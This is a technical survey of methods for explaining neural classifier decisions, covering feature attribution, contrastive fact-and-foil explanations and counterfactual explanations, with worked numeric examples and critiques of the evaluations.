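# Contrastive counterfactual and pattern-based explanations of neural classifiers, compared with feature attribution

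## What a classifier computes and what attribution methods report

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or loan applications into "approve" and "decline". Training adjusts the network's numerical settings, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples, so nobody writes the classification rules by hand. The trained network may classify very well and still give its users no idea why it classified a particular application as "decline".

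Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to explain a classifier's decisions. The most popular, feature attribution, scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) for its contribution to the model's output. Other methods identify what distinguishes the chosen class from a rival class, or find a change to the input that would alter the decision. A smaller body of work estimates what in the data a neuron responds to. These methods can give different explanations for the same model and input, and understanding why starts with what the classifier computes.

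### From input to decision

The network receives its input as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer has one neuron per class. Its output for class $c$ is that class's logit, $f_c(x)$, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

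$$P_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier picks the first class. If the second logit drops from 1 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79 although its own logit is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. Much of the later attribution literature also explains the logit. Below, $f(x)$ without a subscript is the logit of the class being explained.

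Explaining a decision after training means accounting for one output of the network on one input, with the weights fixed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe such an explanation as text or pictures that help a person see how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

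### Baselines and completeness

To say how much a feature contributed, one needs some idea of what the output would have been without it. Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so attribution methods commonly use a baseline, $x'$, a reference input or value that stands for the feature being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline and compare this to the way people assign blame to a cause by implicitly considering its absence. They use an all-black picture as the baseline for images, and for text they use zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other options, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random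 samples from the training set.

With a baseline in place, an attribution method can promise completeness, which means that the scores $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

We can see how much attribution scores depend on the baseline $x'$ in a linear model. Suppose a lender's classifier uses two features, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands. Its logit for "approve" is $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, and its logit for "decline" is always 0. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 gets a logit of 3, so the approval probability is 0.95. In a linear model, the natural score for a feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and these scores are complete for any baseline.

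| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline logit | Score for income | Score for debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no income and no debt | 1 | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| (5, 1), the average applicant | 8 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| (3, 2), someone with the same debt | 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three rows use the same model and applicant. Income counts strongly in the applicant's favour when the baseline is someone who earns nothing, and mildly against her when it is the average applicant, who earns more. The (0, 0) and (3, 2) baselines both leave a total of 2 to explain, yet debt scores −6 with the first and 0 with the second. Sarpong and Commey consider all such answers valid relative to their baselines. That seems right, but it also makes a score nearly uninterpretable when it is reported without its baseline.

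### Methods that use the gradient

The simplest attribution ignores the baseline. Near a given input, a smooth function looks almost linear, and the slopes of that linear approximation play the role of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the size of the slope:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input. For a colour image, the authors keep the largest value among each pixel's three channels. They interpret the result as a map of the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, so it measures sensitivity. The lender's model has slopes of size 2 and 3 for every applicant.

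Multiplying the slope by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, makes the attribution depend on the applicant again. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product, gradient times input, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the applicant above, it gives +8 and −6, which match the zero-baseline row of the table because the first-order estimate is exact in a linear model.

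In a network it can go badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues offer a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the only feature in the model a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

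$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature receives its full score of 1. Completeness holds generally because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output (the fundamental theorem of calculus). In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at evenly spaced points. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. The paper recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in the output.

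Any path from baseline to input gives complete scores, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the method's main guarantees, except possibly the equal treatment of interchangeable features.

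### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works by bookkeeping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output $f(x)$, treat it as a stock of "relevance", and hand it down one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ shares it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

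$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. Each neuron adds up the shares it receives and passes the total further down. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$. A positive score is evidence for the class, and a negative score is evidence against it.

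Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints and acknowledge that more than one rule can satisfy them. For the lender's model, the proportional rule gives income 12 and debt −9. Another rule in the same paper, for linear models, splits the bias evenly between the features and gives 8.5 and −5.5. Both pairs sum to the logit of 3. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function and showed that LRP scores their features differently. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that several attribution methods coincide under certain conditions, despite their different formulas. In a ReLU network without biases, for instance, a standard version of LRP reduces to gradient times input.

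### Methods that switch features on and off

LIME needs no access to the network's interior. Ribeiro and colleagues first cut the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They then switch random selections of parts off, by deleting the words or greying out the patches, and record the classifier's output each time. To these records they fit a linear model $g$ with only a few non-zero weights:

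$$\min_g\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

In this formula, $z$ is an altered input and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The weights of $g$ are the scores. In the original version, $f$ is the class's probability, whereas most of the methods here use the logit. The deleted word or grey patch is the baseline, and the scores need not add up. The authors also point out a limitation. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can show that the tone of the whole picture was responsible.

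Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The features are the players. Imagine adding them to the input one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes as feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

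Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Computing $v(S)$ again requires a stand-in for the absent features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which sets $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The scores then divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, as in the average-applicant row of the table.

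Computing Shapley values exactly requires every subset of features, and twenty features have over a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using LIME's regression with different weights on the altered inputs. They also proved that, for a fixed definition of absence, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the difference between the model's output and its output with every feature absent, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. This result does not settle what absence should mean or make integrated gradients redundant. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, which sets the minimum all along the line from baseline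 to input, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the kind of image classifier whose layers keep track of where in the picture something occurs. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual property at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ positions $p$ of each map, use the averages $\beta_k$ as weights, and keep the positive part of the weighted sum, $H_p$, at each position:

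$$H_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,A^k_p\Big), \qquad \text{where } \beta_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_p}$$

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, which a program then enlarges to cover the photograph. The method uses no baseline, and the map's values do not sum to any particular quantity. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because without that step the maps sometimes highlighted objects of other classes. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not the evidence against it.

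### What a reader can take from the scores

Attribution can reveal that a classifier is right for bad reasons, which accuracy alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

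People now expect much more of these methods. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe using them to check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and choose what to intervene on, as when a bank tells a rejected applicant what to improve. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes attribution as the "explainability layer" of automated decisions in regulated fields. It warns that choosing a method by reputation risks plausible but inaccurate explanations, which matters when someone uses them to contest a decision. In its benchmark on tabular data, no single method consistently performed best.

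Attribution methods are hard to judge because there is usually no correct attribution to compare with. A common test deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the output falls. But an image with parts deleted is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall partly because the image is unusual. Some researchers therefore retrain the model after each deletion, which takes considerable computation. Others replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the attribution scores change. This test can expose a useless method but can't confirm that a method is good. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since methods with different baselines make different comparisons. They add that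 a method that ranks first on one test often ranks last on another.

Attribution scores omit some information about a classifier even when every choice behind them is stated. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method, integrated gradients, does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. For example, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature a score of one half, whether the model is $f = x_1 x_2$ or $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. But setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the product to zero and only halves the average. The scores also concern the logit of a single class, so they do not explain why the classifier preferred that class to a particular alternative, called the foil.

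### Three questions inside one word

Much of the confusion about attribution arises because "explanation" can mean at least three things. One is an account of how much each feature contributed to the output. Attribution methods are designed to measure this, always relative to a baseline. For example, an applicant's income might contribute +8 and her debt −6, relative to a baseline of no income and no debt.

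She may care more about what change would alter the decision. The lender's model switches to "decline" when the logit falls below zero, which happens if her income drops by more than 1.5 or her debt grows by more than 1. Income has the larger score, but a smaller change in debt would lose her the loan. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that changing a feature with a high score may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a different outcome. The sign of a score can also mislead, since her income scores −2 against the average applicant, yet more income would raise her logit. Anyone who knows the baseline and that the model is linear can work back from the score to the weight, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that no such inference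 is safe for neural networks in general.

A scientist or an auditor often wants to know instead what in the data the model responds to. The weight of −3 on debt might be there because indebted borrowers default more often. Or debt might have no connection with default but help the model correct for noise in the income figures, which would make it a suppressor variable. Finding out requires studying how the features vary with each other and with the model's output across many applicants, because the weights a model uses to extract its answer (its filter) can differ greatly from the pattern that the answer follows in the data. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights would cancel noise in one dataset and combine separate pieces of evidence in another.

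## Contrast: why this class rather than that one

A classifier chooses a class by comparing logits, but an ordinary attribution explains only one of them. A feature can have the highest attribution score for the chosen class without affecting the choice, because it raised the rival class's logit by the same amount. Philosophers found this problem in explanations generally, and AI researchers have adopted their formulation of it.

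### Fact and foil

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and argues that such questions contain an unstated "rather than". He calls the set of alternatives it implies the contrast class. Because what someone wants from an explanation depends on the context, he denies that a theory has explanatory power in itself.

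Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates the point with a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India starved when other countries with a drought did not. The government's failure to stock food might explain that. Both causes are real, and which one explains the famine depends on the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind.

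Lipton then asks what a cause must do to explain a contrast. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed that it must be a cause of what happened that would not have caused the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford. But if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would still meet Lewis's condition without explaining why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton instead requires that the cause have no counterpart on the foil's side. He admits that this is too simple, because it leaves open what counts as a counterpart, but it captures why people use foils. Many causes of a car's black smoke are also causes of its running at all, so its owner needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

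Miller (2017) reviewed this literature for AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and adopted Lipton's terms "fact", for the event that occurred, and "foil", for the event that did not. For a classifier, the fact is the class the model chose and the foil is the class it is contrasted with.

A contrastive question can be answered in different forms. If someone asks why the lender's model approved an applicant rather than declining her, the answer could be a slightly different applicant whom the model declines, which is a counterfactual explanation. It could also be a list of scores that divide the difference between the two logits among the features, without altering any input. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the line between contrastive and counterfactual explanations blurs when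 there are only two classes. Any change that overturns the original prediction (the fact) then produces the alternative in the question (the foil), whereas with more classes it may produce a class the question didn't mention.

### Attributing a difference of logits

The simplest contrastive attribution applies an existing method to the logit difference $f_P(x) - f_Q(x)$, where $P$ is the fact and $Q$ the foil. This difference is a sensible quantity to explain because, under softmax, the ratio of the two classes' probabilities is $e^{f_P(x) - f_Q(x)}$, regardless of the other logits.

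Take a classifier with two features and these logits:

$$f_P = 3x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad f_Q = 3x_1 - x_2$$

At the input (1, 1), the logits are 5 for $P$ and 2 for $Q$. Gradient times input gives the scores (3, 2) for $P$, so $x_1$ looks like the main reason for the decision. But the difference between the logits is $3x_2$, for which the same method gives (0, 3). $x_1$ adds 3 to both logits, so setting it to zero leaves $P$ still about 20 times as probable as $Q$.

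A third class, $R$, has $f_R = 2x_2$. Its logit is also 2, so it is as far below $P$'s logit as $Q$'s is, but for the opposite reason.

| Question | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why $P$? | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Why $P$ rather than $Q$? | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Why $P$ rather than $R$? | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With gradient times input, integrated gradients or Shapley values, the scores for the difference between the logits of $P$ and $Q$ equal the scores for $P$ minus the scores for $Q$, provided both classes use the same baseline. This does not hold for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, or for the absolute gradient, which discards signs. With those methods, the program has to subtract the logits before computing the scores.

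In the lender's model, the logit for "decline" is always 0, so the scores for "approve" are also the scores for "approve rather than decline".

### Contrastive gradients

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) builds the contrast from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The network first classifies the image as $P$. The method then computes the loss as if the correct label were $Q$ and sends its gradient back to the last convolutional layer. From there it follows Grad-CAM, using this gradient in place of the logit's. The image and the network's weights stay fixed. The gradient only measures how the network would have to change to classify the image as $Q$.

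For classification, the authors use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_Q$ when $Q$ is the label. Its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_Q) = \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k - \nabla f_Q$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. If the network is nearly certain of $P$, the sum is close to $\nabla f_P$, and the whole expression is close to the gradient of $f_P - f_Q$. For confident predictions, then, this method and the subtraction of logits nearly coincide.

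In Prabhushankar and colleagues' opening example, Grad-CAM explains "spoonbill" by highlighting the bird's body, while the contrast with "flamingo" highlights its neck. Most foils are less informative. The ImageNet photo dataset has 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 possible foils. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 maps for a photograph of a bull mastiff and report that most of them are the same. The maps for "rather than a golf ball" and "rather than a minibus" both highlight the dog's face. Given the formula, this is probably because nothing in the photograph affects the golf-ball logit much, so subtracting its gradient changes little and the map roughly matches the one for "why bull mastiff?". When the foil is "boxer", a similar breed, the map highlights the snout.

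The foil can also be a number. A network that rates image quality scored a distorted photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58. The map for "rather than 0.75" marks distortion in the lighthouse, and the map for "rather than 1" adds the cliff and parts of the sky. The paper offers appealing examples but doesn't measure whether the highlighted regions determine which of the two classes the network chooses.

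### Counterfactual-based saliency maps

Counterfactual contrastive explanation (CCE), which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, does alter the image, but only as an intermediate step. Its output is a pair of heatmaps. To answer "why $P$ rather than $Q$?", an optimiser first searches for an altered image $x^c$ close to the original $x$:

$$\min_{x^c}\; f_P(x^c)^2 - f_Q(x^c)^2 + \lambda\, D\big(f_{\text{rest}}(x), f_{\text{rest}}(x^c)\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert x - x^c\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

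The aim is to lower the logit of $P$ and raise that of $Q$. The third term penalises the mean squared change in the logits of the other classes, and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the alteration. The squares are an odd choice because, if the logit of $Q$ starts below zero, pushing it further down improves the second term.

The second step computes a Grad-CAM-style weighted sum of feature maps for class $Q$, on both the original and the altered image, and keeps the negative values. The third step subtracts one result from the other. The negative map shows where the altered image has the higher value, which means the alteration has strengthened evidence for $Q$. The positive map shows where the original has the higher value. The experiments averaged over five altered images and five noisy copies of the original.

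CCE also addresses why the network classifies one image as $P$ and another as $Q$. Wang and colleagues split this into two contrastive questions, one for each image, and use them to compare a photograph of an ostrich with an adversarial example that the network classifies as a bustard.

For "flamingo rather than spoonbill", the two Grad-CAM maps are almost alike, but CCE's negative map singles out the head. Its positive map covers the body, which the authors interpret as showing features the two birds share. Under Lipton's condition, the answer should not include shared features, so it is unclear what a user should do with the positive map.

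CCE beat contrastive gradients on a benchmark that removes and restores pixels in order of their scores (40.99 against 35.82 on one network, VGG-19). But these comparisons used CCE's maps for "why $P$?", so the result is only weak evidence of how well CCE answers contrastive questions. In addition, 100 students rated how far each kind of map convinced them of the model's result, and CCE averaged 4.34 out of 5 against 4.02 for Grad-CAM. These ratings measure persuasion, and a map can persuade people without teaching them anything about the model.

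### Removing what confused classes share

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, contrast the chosen class with several foils at once. Their method, CASE, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_P$ of the class's score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Look up the classes that the network most often confuses with $P$ on held-out images. The main experiments use three.
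3. Compute the gradient for each of these classes and average them to get $\bar g$.
4. Remove from $g_P$ the part that points along $\bar g$:

$$g_P^{\perp} = g_P - \frac{\langle g_P, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

5. Weight the feature maps by what is left and finish as in Grad-CAM.

Step 4 is a projection, not a subtraction of logits. In the two-feature example, with $Q$ as the only confused class, $g_P = (3, 2)$ and $\bar g = (3, -1)$. The fraction is 7/10, and the remainder is (0.9, 2.7). CASE reduces the component for the shared feature $x_1$ from 3 to 0.9 but does not eliminate it, although $x_1$ does not help distinguish $P$ from $Q$.

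The projection also ignores how strongly the foil responds. If the foil's logit is doubled to $f_Q = 6x_1 - 2x_2$, $P$ still has the higher logit at (1, 1), 5 against 4, but $x_1$ now favours $Q$, and the difference of logits gives the scores (−3, 4). CASE still gives (0.9, 2.7), because only the length of $\bar g$ has changed. A positive CASE score therefore means that a feature supports the class in a way unusual among its rivals, but it does not guarantee that the feature favours the class over the foil.

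### Do the maps change with the class?

Williamson and colleagues introduced CASE along with a test of whether saliency maps, as researchers call these heatmaps, depend on the class one asks about. For each correctly classified image, they made one map for the class the network ranked first and one for the class it ranked second, then measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% significance level showed that the median overlap was below one half. This is a lenient standard, since two unrelated maps would share about 5% of their top pixels.

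Grad-CAM and four related methods, which weight the feature maps differently, were tested on four network architectures trained on ImageNet. Half of the 20 combinations of method and architecture failed.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
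| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last column repeats the DenseNet test at a different layer of the same network, and four of the five older methods go from pass to fail. Whether a Grad-CAM map is specific to its class therefore depends partly on the choice of layer, which few users think about. For the second dataset, CIFAR-100, the paper reports results only for DenseNet, retrained five times, and every method passed.

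The failures are hard to dismiss. If the maps for a network's first and second choices mostly coincide, neither map can show a user why the network preferred the first. The success of CASE is weaker evidence, because a contrastive method's design almost guarantees that it passes the test. A map of $f_P - f_Q$ is the negative of a map of $f_Q - f_P$, so their positive parts cannot overlap, even if both maps are useless. The projection in CASE also reduces overlap.

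Williamson and colleagues also blanked out the top 5% of pixels and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class $P$ fell. CASE did significantly better than two of the five methods on ConvNeXt, and no differently from any of them on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, CASE (a fall of 0.132) did worse than LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) but better than Grad-CAM++ (0.102), though the paper's text wrongly says Grad-CAM++ did better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues argue that the regions that distinguish a class need not be the ones whose removal lowers its probability most. That is plausible, but it means this test can't settle whether CASE finds the right regions. A fall in the probability of $P$ also does not show which class gained. A better test would blank out the regions and track the gap between $P$ and its foils. The paper does not compare CASE with any other contrastive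 method.

### Do people explain by contrast?

Much of the enthusiasm for these methods rests on the claim that when people ask why something happened, they mean why it happened rather than something else. Miller's *Explainable AI* (2017) reports that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who study explanation hold that all why-questions are contrastive in this way, even when nobody mentions the alternative, or foil. It also notes dissenters, who think that some questions about a plain fact have no foil and call for an account of how the fact came about.

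Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested part of this claim in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one setting, annotators marked the words that show why the person is, say, a nurse. In the other, they marked the words that show why the person is a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each setting.

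The contrastive question produced shorter answers, four words on average instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked words such as "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Otherwise the answers were similar. Agreement between the two settings ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who answered the same question agreed with each other about as much.

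The parallel comparison on language models used the difference of logits as the contrastive version. It measured the correlation between contrastive and ordinary scores in three families of fine-tuned models, with three sizes in each family.

| Model family | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
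| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

On two sentiment datasets with only positive and negative classes, the correlation between contrastive and ordinary scores for RoBERTa was above 0.99. This is unsurprising because a two-class model tends to learn logits that are equal in size and opposite in sign, so subtracting one from the other only doubles the scores. The contrastive scores also matched the human annotations no better than the ordinary ones did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily give contrastive explanations.

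The study is useful evidence against the idea that a foil always transforms an explanation, but weaker evidence against the claim about people. The instructions for the supposedly non-contrastive setting listed all five occupations, so those annotators knew the alternatives. If van Fraassen is right, they were answering a contrastive question too, with four foils instead of one. The agreement figures are also compatible with a real difference between the settings. In a 50-word biography, if one person marks four words that all lie within another person's eight, kappa is 0.63, even though the shorter answer omits half of the longer one. A contrast should have this kind of effect, because it should remove shared evidence. (The shorter answers aren't clear evidence for contrast either, because the annotators who gave them were told to leave out words that fit the foil.) Finally, the study looked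 at explanations people give, whereas the argument for contrastive methods mostly concerns the ones they ask for.

For the models, scores with and without a foil can correlate highly across all the words even when the top-ranked words differ. In one nurse's biography, which the researchers picked by hand, the highest-scoring word changed from "worked" to "abortion" when they added a foil. They also found that the two kinds of score are more alike when the model is more certain. Contrast seems to matter most in close decisions between similar classes, and the researchers expect that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results.

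### Who chooses the foil

The software usually supplies the foil. CASE takes its foils from the network's past confusions, and other methods take the nearest alternative outcome. A program can make these choices without asking anyone, but they may have little to do with what puzzled the user. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* argues that the foil should be the answer the user would have given, and its method predicts that answer with a separate model. This is closer to Miller's account, in which the foil is often the event someone expected. The prediction can be wrong, and letting the user name the foil avoids that risk.

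An explanation can miss the question when the foil is left implicit. In an example from Miller's review, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't help someone who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an unspoken foil is generally narrower than "anything else". "He was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies the same distinction to classifiers, using a model that labels someone a dentist. Medical vocabulary might explain why the model chose dentist rather than accountant, but not why it chose dentist rather than surgeon.

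Explaining the probability of $P$ instead of its logit does not avoid the choice of foil. The gradient of $\log p_P$ is an average of the contrasts with every other class, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-class example, gradient times input on $\log p_P$ gives both features the same small score, 0.14, because it averages two opposite contrasts, and the result matches neither. Taking the runner-up as the foil is also unreliable here, because $Q$ and $R$ tie for second place, so a tiny change in the input would switch the foil and move the explanation from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only the scores can't tell which foil was used.

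## Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the decision

The contrastive methods described so far produce scores or heatmaps for the original input. A counterfactual explanation shows why a model chose one class rather than another by giving a second input, close to the original, that the model classifies differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a specified other output if those variables had had specified other values and everything else had stayed the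 same.

A counterfactual is one fact about the model's behaviour at a nearby point, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It comes from the network itself, whereas LIME uses a simplified model that can misdescribe the network. A counterfactual does not show how the network reaches its output. Wachter and colleagues consider that an advantage, since an applicant could do little with a description of millions of weights.

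A counterfactual gives the model's decisions for the original input and the altered one, but it doesn't show what the model does between those two points or beyond the second. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a credit model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. An applicant told that she needs a longer employment record could wait too long and be no better off.

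### The objective, term by term

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and let an optimiser adjust the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual and $y'$ is the target output. The squared term penalises a candidate whose output is far from $y'$, and $d(x, x')$ penalises a candidate that is itself far from $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. In practice, the program solves for $x'$, then increases $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

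For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, no search is necessary. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. At the input (1, 1) the logit is 2, so a counterfactual has to lower it by 2. Moving at right angles to the weight vector $w$ adds distance without changing the logit, so the shortest route by Euclidean (straight-line) distance runs along $w$:

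$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w = (1, 1) - \frac{2}{10}\,(3, 1) = (0.4,\ 0.8)$$

Now measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in the features. One unit of change in feature $k$ moves the logit by $|w_k|$, so the cheapest option is to make the whole change in the feature with the largest weight:

$$x'_k = x_k - \frac{f(x)}{w_k} \quad \text{for the } k \text{ with the largest } |w_k|$$

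This gives (1/3, 1). The second feature appears in only one of the two explanations, although the model and the input are the same. Both points lie on the boundary between the classes, and any further step in the same direction changes the decision.

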